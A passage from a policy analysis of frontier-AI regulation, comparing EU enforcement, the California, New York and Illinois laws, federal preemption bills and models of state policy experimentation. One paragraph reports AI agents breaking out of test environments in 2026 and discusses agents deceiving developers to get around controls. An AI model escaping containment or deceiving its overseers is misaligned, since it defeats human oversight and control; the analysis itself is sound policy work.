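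Political pressure is harder to measure. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so it has more reason than a specialised regulator would to hesitate before fining OpenAI. There is no public evidence that it has held back in the two AI cases. National authorities face pressure too, and Ireland's critics have long suspected that the country's dependence on American technology companies affects its regulator.

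The main difference from data protection is that the AI Board can't overrule the Commission when it gets something wrong. In data protection, other national authorities forced Ireland, the lead supervisor, to raise its fines and change its legal reasoning. Marcelin describes the AI Board's role as advisory and co-ordinating, and the scientific panel's alerts don't bind the AI Office either.

Companies can challenge the Commission's fines in court, but governments have fewer options if they think the Commission has been too lenient. If the Commission decides not to open a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, no national authority can enforce the model rules in its place. A government could sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would have to show that the Commission had a legal duty to act, not just the power to.

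## What is gained by letting governments try different rules

A second authority can catch what the first one missed only if it knows what to look for, and nobody yet knows which rules for frontier models work best. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A single rule for 27 countries makes that evidence harder to gather in one respect, because it leaves none of them without the rule for comparison.

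Letting governments try different rules might produce the missing evidence. US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) notes that people have since used his remark to argue for letting states decide on matters from assisted suicide to medical marijuana.

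For frontier models, the argument is that Illinois can require outside audits of developers while California does not. After a few years, officials compare the results, and other governments copy whichever rule worked better. This works only if someone measures the results, the two states are similar enough to compare, and each state's rule acts mainly within that state. Each of these conditions is hard to meet for the American laws on frontier models, and economists had doubts about the argument long before AI.

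### Why governments wait for others to go first

The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman published an early sceptical model in 1980. In it, a government that tries a new policy bears the risk of failure alone, while other governments can copy a success without taking that risk. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to let another state go first, and the country ends up with too few experiments.

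In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2015) model governments that choose which policy to try as well as whether to experiment. Earlier models had left out the choice of policy. The example below applies the conditions from their working paper, Callander and Harstad (2013), to invented amounts of money.

Suppose a new safety rule has a 40% chance of working. If it works, it is worth $100 million to any state that adopts it, and a trial costs $30 million. A state on its own would run the trial, because it could expect a benefit of $40 million. But suppose a neighbour is already testing a different rule that would suit both states equally well. A second trial then helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, and the chance of that is:

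0.4 × 0.6 = 24%

The state would pay $30 million for an expected benefit of $24 million, so it waits for its neighbour's result. But the second trial would have been worth running for the two states together, because both could adopt the successful rule, raising the expected benefit to $48 million.

Neither state can order the other to run a trial, but it can make its own rule less attractive to copy. Suppose the neighbour's rule would fit the first state badly, so that adopting it would cost that state an extra $D million compared with using its own. A trial now has a further benefit. If both trials succeed, which happens 16% of the time, the state can keep its own rule and avoid the bad fit. It runs the trial if:

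24 + 0.16 × D ≥ 30

A neighbour will run its own trial once copying the first state's rule would cost it at least $37.5 million. A state that wants its neighbour to experiment may therefore choose a rule that costs this much to copy, even if another rule would suit the state itself better. Both states then run trials, but neither can make much use of the other's results. Callander and Harstad show that the states would do better together if they chose rules closer to each other's needs.

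If two states are very similar, one experiments and the other waits to copy the result. States with very different needs don't have this problem, since neither wants to copy the other. So moderately different states can end up better off than similar ones, contrary to the usual view that federations work best when their members are alike.

#### How a promise of later harmonisation can help

Now suppose both states know that a central government will eventually impose one of the two rules on everyone. If only one trial succeeds, the central government picks that rule. If both succeed or both fail, each rule has an even chance. A successful trial therefore raises a state's chance of keeping its own rule by half, whatever happens to the neighbour's trial, and the condition becomes:

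24 + 0.2 × D ≥ 30

D now has to reach only 30, so the states don't need to make their rules as different to get each other to experiment. They are in effect competing to write the national rule. That competition also draws their proposals towards the middle, because the central government is more likely to choose a moderate one.

The promise of harmonisation can discourage trials if the rules are likely to work, because a state might run a successful trial and then have to give up its rule for its neighbour's. With a 60% chance of success instead of 40%, D would have to reach 20 with harmonisation but only about 16.7 without it. Harmonisation also has a drawback after the trials, because it forces the same rule on two states that may each have found one that suits them.

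In a 2015 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Callander says a "clumsy central government" can help by nudging states in the same direction without dictating much. The model is theoretical and wasn't written with AI in mind. Callander also assumes that everyone can see which trials succeeded before the central government chooses, which is the hardest condition to reproduce with frontier models.

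### Three American laws with one template

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) counts nearly 1,200 AI bills in American states, of which about 150 became law. Only California, New York and Illinois have laws that deal comprehensively with frontier developers.

John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He thinks compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. He accurately describes the laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it, but none sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

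The table adds the EU's rules for comparison. The EU's reporting deadlines are those in the voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same | Presumed over 10^25, or designated by the Commission |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
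| Safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Signatories of the Code give theirs to the AI Office |
| Outside checks | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Annual independent audit from January 2028 | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
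| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A fine of $1 million is 0.005% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year. Under the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must report incidents, but only those above the revenue threshold face civil penalties. The same is true in New York. At least under these provisions, a well-funded start-up that has trained a huge model but has no product yet would not be fined for failing to report.

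#### Short deadlines for few incidents

The state deadlines apply to fewer events than the EU's, though they look stricter. All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If thieves copied the American company's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the company would probably not have to tell any of the states. It would have to tell the AI Office within five days if it had signed the Code.

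The AI agents that broke out of test environments in summer 2026 raise a similar problem. California's law was the only one of the three in force at the time. Nobody seems to have died or been injured, so the law probably required a report only if an agent had deceived its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Breaking into another company's computers might not have been enough on its own to require a report.

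#### What each state copied and changed

California's governor vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. SB 53 followed the group's recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch".

New York's legislature passed a different law, the first version of the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California adopted SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), a copy of the original penalty clause. The legislature had also approved an audit requirement, which was dropped after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*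 (2026).

The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions almost word for word. It keeps a 72-hour deadline, which can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. It also requires large developers to register with the state and pay for the office that supervises them. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the registration website opened on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January.

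Charging developers may be the most useful thing New York added. In Callander and Harstad's model, governments are more willing to experiment when it costs them less, and New York has moved much of that cost to the companies. If New York can hire good staff this way, other states could do the same without taking money from schools or roads.

Illinois copied New York's deadline and penalties and brought back the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither of the earlier laws has an equivalent. Reports of critical incidents go to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Developers have some time to prepare, because the audit and the framework both start in 2028, according to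 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that auditors need the time too, because few people know how to do this work.

The audit will check whether a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version from May, let auditors see unredacted documents and barred developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result. But a company with a vague framework will pass more easily than one that made precise promises, so a good result won't necessarily mean that the model is safe.

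#### Convergence before any results

Dunne (2026), writing for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, thinks the three laws look like an intentionally coordinated set, with California providing transparency, New York faster reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois the audit. A developer can meet most of the requirements of all three with one set of documents. This helps the developer but leaves fewer differences between the laws to compare. New York could have tested whether a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was workable, but its lawmakers dropped the ban before the law took effect.

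The contest to write the national rule that Callander and Harstad describe may explain some of this convergence. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a state-led push for a national framework. Illinois's governor said Congress should pass something similar, and Congress has been considering bills that would override or preserve state laws. A state that hopes its law will be the model for federal law has good reason to keep it close to other states' laws. But lobbying and the wish to spare companies extra paperwork would produce the same result, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most.

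In the model, the central government picks a rule that has worked, but Congress would currently have to choose without knowing which rules work. If it overrode the state laws without replacing them, the contest would have no prize, and states would have less reason to pay for the next experiment.

### Nobody has measured the outcomes yet

California's law has applied for less than a year. The state's first report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, the day New York's law and much of Illinois's take effect. New York and Illinois therefore copied California's text before anyone knew whether the law worked.

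*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer (Ziosi 2026), describes SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The law requires companies to disclose how they manage risks and gives the government some power to check. Each year, a state department must also recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, so that the threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't become outdated.

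But outsiders will see little of the evidence. The three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's annual report, and New York's from 2028, must combine incidents and remove names. With perhaps ten companies covered, officials may have to leave out almost all the detail that would help Denmark or Colorado write a better law, because readers could otherwise guess which company was involved.

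The reports may also contain little detail. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises the state laws for requiring developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. New York may learn from a short statement within 72 hours that something went wrong but not why, and the company may have deleted the logs by the time anyone asks.

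Sharing the reports among governments would help. New York's office may send them to other government bodies, while California's law mentions the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", a phrase that may not cover agencies in other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel.

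#### Why incident counts won't settle the question

Even complete reports would leave a statistical problem. Suppose ten large developers each have a 10% chance of a critical incident in any year, and audits would cut that to 5%. These numbers are invented and treat the companies as independent. If audits did nothing, the chance of a year without any incident would still be:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Illinois officials would therefore learn very little from a first year without incidents. Over five years they could expect five incidents if audits were useless and 2.5 if they worked. But even if audits were useless, there would be an 11% chance of two or fewer incidents, which would look like success. The companies would also have replaced their models several times by then, so officials couldn't be sure whether the audits or the new models had caused any drop in incidents.

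More frequent events would make better measures. Officials could count how often auditors find that a company has broken its own framework, how long it takes to fix the problem, and how many near misses it records. The May version of the Illinois bill would help, since it required companies to publish redacted audit reports and to put summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format. A falling number of problems could still mean that companies had learned what auditors look for, but tracking these events would be more informative than waiting for a catastrophe.

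#### The same companies are in every state

Comparing states' rules also works only if behavior differs between the states, as it can with minimum wages or speed limits. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the same models in California, New York and Illinois. A developer that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours will probably send California the same report that day, since the report is already written. California's 15-day deadline will then make little difference, and nobody will learn whether 15 days would have been enough.

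The Illinois audit will similarly cover the framework that a company uses everywhere. California's residents will benefit if the audit finds problems, and its officials will be able to read what the company publishes. California therefore has little reason to set up its own audit, which is the free-riding that Rose-Ackerman described. Because the audited framework also applies in California, the state can't serve as the unaudited comparison.

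Researchers could compare the same companies before and after audits begin in 2028, but other things will change too, including the models and perhaps federal law. Comparing companies with one another may be more useful. All three laws let each developer write its own framework, so companies in the same state will take different approaches to the same risk. If one company requires a second team to approve every release and another doesn't, researchers might learn from their records which approach catches more problems, although the comparison could be skewed if safer companies are more likely to adopt the stricter approach.

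### When a failed experiment hurts other places

Brandeis's description of state experiments as posing no risk to the rest of the country fits frontier models poorly. If a looser state rule let a company release a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, the disease could spread to other states.

Suppose a state with 4% of the American population could attract $500 million of investment by loosening its rules, but doing so would raise the chance of a disaster costing the country $100 billion by one percentage point. The expected national cost is $1 billion, and the state's share would be $40 million if the damage were spread evenly across the population. The state would gain $460 million from the experiment, while the country as a whole would lose $500 million. These numbers are invented and leave out harm abroad, which would make the total loss larger.

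By contrast, a state that tries an extra safeguard faces the political opposition itself, while people elsewhere get much of the benefit. If the safeguard doesn't work, companies will have wasted money and perhaps delayed some products, but nobody will be in more danger unless the safeguard replaced a better one. Trying extra safeguards is therefore easier to justify than trying fewer, at least for risks that cross borders.

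Added safeguards can still do lasting damage. An article in Lawfare warns that early rules for a general-purpose technology may protect established companies, which can best afford to comply, and keep out newcomers with better ideas. This harm is hard to measure because it includes products that were never developed. The three state laws reduce the risk by applying their heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but this also means that a smaller company with a dangerous model faces less scrutiny.

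A commentary on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website argues that states shouldn't experiment with rules on training, because a separate model for one state could cost a billion dollars and everyone else would therefore get the model that satisfied California. This is a good objection to state rules on what goes into a model. It is much weaker against the current laws, which mostly require documents, reports and audits, although a developer might change its training after an audit criticised it.

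The EU and the American states can also be seen as a larger experiment. Compared with the states, the EU has fines hundreds of times higher for a large company, a lower threshold and a regulator that can demand access to the model. But the same few developers are again subject to both sets of rules. If their models became safer in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether the EU's rules, California's rules or the companies' own efforts were responsible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and foreign governments also still disagree about key definitions, which makes their records harder to compare.

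### Sandboxes test products more than rules

The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes are the main official form of experiment in the EU. Governments have until August 2027 to set one up, a year longer than the original Act allowed. A company in a sandbox follows an agreed plan and receives a report at the end on what it did.

The Danish firm could use a sandbox to find out whether its hiring tool treats older applicants fairly and whether its records would satisfy the authority. The authority would learn how such tools work and where the Act is unclear. Neither would learn whether a different rule would protect applicants better, because the sandbox doesn't relax the Act's requirements.

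*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) examines whether the sandboxes are likely to achieve their aims. Ahern, a law professor in Dublin and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, worries that national sandboxes will interpret the Act differently and that companies will look for the most convenient one. Governments have some reason to compete for these companies, since a popular sandbox might attract them to the country.

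The Act is meant to make the choice of country matter less. It requires the Commission to write common rules so that every country recognises participation in any sandbox and gives it the same legal effect. This could spread bad decisions as quickly as good ones. If a lenient sandbox accepted weak evidence that the Danish tool was fair, authorities in 26 other countries would still have to take the sandbox's report into account.

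Companies should still gain less from shopping around for a sandbox than from shopping around for a financial licence. Ahern explains that a sandbox can't give a company a presumption that its product complies with the Act, so the Danish authority could still find the hiring tool in breach after reading a favourable report from Malta. Ahern therefore thinks some companies may prefer to follow a harmonised standard, especially if they also worry about showing confidential information to a regulator.

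Financial regulators have used sandboxes since 2016, but evidence on their effects is limited. Ahern lists 19 EU countries that had one for financial technology in 2024. Studies have found that venture investment in such companies tends to rise when a country introduces a sandbox, though those countries may already have been becoming more attractive to investors. The success of admitted companies is also weak evidence, because an authority that picks the ten most promising of 100 applicants can expect them to do well whether or not the sandbox helps. Policymakers report mixed results for competition. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time for each company they admit, so a general advice service may help many more small firms for the same money.

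The sandboxes matter much less for frontier models, since they don't change a developer's duties for the underlying model. They could still reveal faults that come from the model. National authorities must send the AI Office annual reports on their sandboxes. If three authorities reported the same failure in products built on the American company's model, the AI Office would have a reason to question the developer.

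## Ways to keep national rules and supervision aligned

Governments can keep their AI rules and supervisors aligned through instruments that range from loose promises to follow shared principles, which each government carries out as it likes, to handing the work to a central authority. Tighter instruments leave governments less freedom and often cost more money, but they don't always fix more, because each one addresses a different problem.

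### Promises that each government keeps in its own way

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the Council's 46 members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. Countries that join must apply principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination to their public authorities. For private companies, they can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", and they must declare which.

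The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to companies directly, the EU will apply them through the AI Act, and Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it doesn't specify. All three comply with the convention, so the American company could face very different duties in countries that have accepted the same text.

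The convention is not yet in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026, 21 had signed but only the EU had ratified, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. Because the EU is not a Council member, the convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from the 15 members that have signed. It would take effect three to four months later. It would change little for frontier models in the EU, where the AI Act already applies, and it sets no test that a model must pass.

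At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds. At the same summit, 27 governments and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced none.

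The Seoul commitments still helped to align the laws that followed. CSIS found that safety frameworks recur in American and international rules, and that the most demanding US state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A voluntary commitment can give lawmakers in different places the same model to copy, but this does less for safety if the model is a document whose contents the company decides.

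#### The 2026 push for a global agreement

The EU wants a firmer arrangement. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report from November 2026 that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping the United States will be more willing now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU was pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. There is no agreed text, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress would take time.

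Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, and the open letter to EU leaders on AI enforcement supports the idea. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis. The older board can review countries' rules and publish criticism, but its decisions aren't binding.

Banking also shows that such criticism may achieve little. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which writes global standards for bank capital, graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", partly because of their lighter treatment of loans to small firms. The EU kept that treatment and later extended it. Everyone could see the difference, which is useful, but the committee could not make the EU remove it.

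### Warning other countries before a rule is final

Directive (EU) 2015/1535 requires EU governments to share draft technical rules for products and online services with one another before adopting them. A government sends its draft to the Commission, which publishes it in a database. The government must then normally wait three months before adopting the rules. If the Commission or another member state issues a "detailed opinion" that the draft would obstruct the single market, the wait becomes six months for products and four for online services. The Commission can impose a longer delay when EU lawmakers are working on the same subject.

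The notification procedure works partly because governments that ignore it can lose the ability to enforce their rules. In *CIA Security*, a 1996 case about Belgian burglar alarms, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must refuse to apply a technical rule that the government should have notified but didn't. A company can rely on this ruling in a national court without waiting for the Commission to sue.

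Italy's AI law went through the procedure as a bill, and in November 2024 the Commission replied with a detailed opinion asking Italy to bring the text closer to the AI Act. This is probably why the final law includes a clause saying it adds no obligations beyond the Act's. Italy still added quite a lot, as the rule on parental consent shows, so the procedure narrowed the differences without removing them.

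If Denmark drafted the hypothetical law requiring a Danish laboratory to test frontier models, the American company and the 26 other EU governments could read it months before it took effect. A three-month delay is a small burden compared with the nine-year dispute over Germany's building products, and the directive makes an exception for rules that address urgent dangers.

But advance notice only covers written rules. A government doesn't have to notify the Commission that its authority has hired no staff, or that its inspectors have started demanding twice as many records from the Danish firm.

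### Supervisors who review each other

In a peer review, experts from other countries examine how a national authority and its inspectors work, and publish what they find. ESMA's review of the Cypriot authority, for example, seems to have led to better supervision.

The weakness of peer review is that reviewers may have to judge colleagues who will later judge them. Between 2007 and 2015 about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. The Danish authority supervised the bank, the Estonian authority was responsible for money-laundering controls at the branch, and each later said the other was responsible. The European Banking Authority, which co-ordinates national bank supervisors, investigated whether the two had broken EU law. In April 2019 its board, made up of the heads of the national supervisors, rejected a proposed finding that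 the two authorities had done so.

EU product law, which also applies to AI systems, already provides for peer reviews of market surveillance authorities "wishing to participate". The authorities with the most to hide are presumably the least likely to volunteer. Compulsory reviews by people who don't sit on one another's boards would be more useful and wouldn't need many staff.

### Accepting another country's test data

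Countries that want to avoid repeating tests can agree to accept one another's data. OECD countries have done this for chemicals since 1981, under a scheme called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in Japan tests a pesticide following an OECD test guideline and the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, authorities in France or Canada must accept the data for their own assessments. Several non-OECD countries, including India and Brazil, also take part.

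The scheme requires countries to accept each other's data, but not the conclusions drawn from it. France can accept Japan's data on a pesticide and still ban it. This makes mutual acceptance easier to agree on than a common rule, since each government still decides how much risk to allow.

In a 2019 report, the OECD estimated that its chemicals work saves governments and industry a net total of more than €309 million a year, largely because companies don't have to repeat tests. The OECD was assessing its own programme, and the figure depends on assumptions about how many tests countries would otherwise have demanded. Still, toxicity studies are expensive and the scheme has lasted 45 years, so the savings are probably large.

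#### What AI testing would need

Good laboratory practice grew out of a scandal in the 1970s, when American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a laboratory whose studies companies had used to get many products approved, had fabricated results. Governments now inspect laboratories and check that they keep the raw data, so an official in Paris doesn't have to rely on the reputation of a laboratory in Osaka. Nobody runs a comparable international inspection scheme for AI evaluators.

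AI testing also lacks settled methods. The OECD has well over 100 test guidelines for chemicals, which specify details such as doses, durations and how to report results. The international network of AI institutes finished its first guide to best practice only this year. The joint tests showed how much a score can change with the tasks and settings.

AI models pose two further problems that chemicals don't. A developer may update a model between two tests, whereas a pesticide sample stays the same. Publishing test questions can also undermine an AI test, because a developer can train a model on them, while a chemical test method still works after it is published. AI authorities could deal with the first problem by recording exactly which version they tested. To deal with the second, they would need to share secret questions with each other but not with developers, which requires a good deal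 of trust.

The cost of a scheme would also be spread over far fewer frontier models than chemicals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspecting laboratories and maintaining test guidelines costs €5 million a year and each repeated test costs €500,000. The scheme pays for itself if it prevents ten repeats a year. If five governments each test ten new models a year, there are at most four repeats per model, or 40 in total. The scheme would therefore save money only if governments would otherwise run more than a quarter of those repeats. Most governments don't currently run such tests, so the case for sharing AI data rests less on saving money than on letting small authorities use tests they could never run themselves.

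A government can accept the data and still keep the right to retest, which would help it catch faulty tasks like those in the joint tests.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

The United States has debated for the past year whether Congress should displace state AI laws. A federal floor would set minimum duties that states could exceed, while a ceiling would prevent states from going beyond the federal rules. These options correspond to minimum and maximum harmonisation in the EU.

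President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order also called for draft legislation. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

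#### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who objected that the draft turned a floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. LawAI, a legal think tank, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written because it wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

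On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State rules it would displace | Rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Rules requiring developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report safety incidents |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |
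| California's rule on publishing summaries of training data | Displaced | Apparently survives |
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | "Federalized" | Main duties displaced |
| Developers with heavier duties | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in three years |
| Role of state attorneys general | Can enforce the federal standards | Can enforce them after opting in |

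The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended displacing California's rule on training data by pointing out that the rule applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as frontier companies. The July bill drops both that argument and the broader preemption, since a summary of training data is mostly unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The federal ceiling would be stricter on several points than the state laws it replaced. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, which the states don't require. Small frontier developers could face fines for failing to report, and each day a violation continued could bring another fine of up to $1 million. The very largest developers would need a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, not just whether they followed their own framework. Federal officials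 could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

#### Gaps in the wording

Section 9 of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on the three subjects. The phrase could mean obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, or any that go beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, which suggests the broader meaning. But a court would start with the text, and a company facing a fine in Illinois would have a strong reason to ask for a ruling.

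The three subjects (disclosure, audits and reports) also leave out safety standards, which might matter most to a developer. Read literally, Section 9 would therefore let a state ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's first bill did. A developer could still argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal power to suspend models, so the states' freedom to set safety standards is uncertain.

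State duties could also lapse before federal ones replace them. The bill gives federal officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and set up a channel for incident reports, but Section 9 has no delayed start date. In comments published by Capitol Releases, supporters of the bill have asked Congress to leave the state laws in place until the federal requirements are ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no route for reporting violations.

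#### Why a ceiling needs a good enforcer

Making rules uniform can weaken protection, as it did in American mortgage lending. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, exempted them from state laws against predatory lending. The economists Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that national banks then made more loans with risky features in states that had such laws. The exemption gave those banks one set of rules across the country, but it removed a protection that the federal supervisor didn't adequately replace. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010, after the financial crisis.

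The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this danger by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal rules. California, for example, could sue a developer that the Justice Department had ignored, but it would have to pause its case if the Justice Department sued over the same violation, so the developer wouldn't have to fight both at once. Companies would follow one set of rules, which more than one authority could enforce. The AI Act doesn't offer this arrangement for frontier models.

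#### What a floor would cost

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the uniform standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Frontier developers mostly don't face such a patchwork yet, because the three state laws are so similar. In November 2026 Trahan moved towards making the standard a floor, with a revision that would preserve stricter state laws. A floor would add little to developers' compliance costs at first, but those costs would grow if many states added different audits or deadlines.

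One compromise between a uniform rule and many separate ones is to allow a single alternative. For decades, US federal law stopped states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but let California apply for permission to set stricter ones, which other states could copy. Carmakers faced at most two standards instead of 50. But the arrangement depended on continued federal support, and in 2025 Congress and the president cancelled several of California's permissions.

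None of the federal proposals is law. By early September, the FRONTIER Act had been referred to two House committees, with no further action (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senate negotiators from both parties were discussing whether to require developers to prevent catastrophic risks, let the federal government block unsafe models, and displace state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). They had not published a text. A separate bipartisan group in the House published its own plan on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities, under a president who has tried to stop the states from regulating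 AI.

### One supervisor for the largest companies

The tightest form of alignment is a common supervisor. Euro-area governments agreed in 2012 to give their largest banks one, the European Central Bank, after several national supervisors turned out to have been too lenient with their own banks in the financial crisis. Spain's Bankia, for example, sold shares to the public in 2011 under national supervision and needed about €22 billion of public money soon afterwards.

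Before taking over bank supervision in November 2014, the ECB examined 130 banks. It found that they had overvalued their assets by €48 billion and that 25 of them were short of capital by a total of €25 billion. National supervisors had been watching the same banks for years, so the exercise is good evidence that a new examiner can find problems that a familiar one has missed. The national supervisors took part in the examination, which suggests that many had the skill to find these problems but had lacked the incentive or the common method.

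The ECB directly supervises a little over 100 banking groups, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets. Teams of ECB staff and national examiners do the daily work. National authorities still supervise the thousands of smaller banks, but the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them if it thinks this is necessary for consistency.

#### What changed under the ECB

Carlo Altavilla and three other economists, most of them at the ECB, used loan records from 15 countries to compare lending by banks under central and national supervision. Central supervision reduced lending to very risky firms and increased lending to firms that had kept up their payments. The effect was stronger for banks in countries under financial stress, where national supervisors would have had the most reason to be lenient. The ECB has an interest in this result, but loan records are much better evidence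 than a supervisor's own account of its work.

The move to ECB supervision also had drawbacks. Franco Fiordelisi, Ornella Ricci and Francesco Stentella Lopes found that banks about to come under the ECB cut their lending more than other banks did, apparently to look stronger before the examination. Some healthy firms probably found it harder to borrow for a while. Banks also paid the ECB more than €600 million in supervisory fees for 2024.

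#### The gap that money laundering exposed

Central supervision of euro-area banks covered their finances but left the enforcement of money laundering rules to national authorities. The European Central Bank (ECB) had supervised the finances of ABLV, a Latvian bank, since 2014, but had no power to investigate money laundering there. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV of institutionalised money laundering. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared the bank failing or likely to fail.

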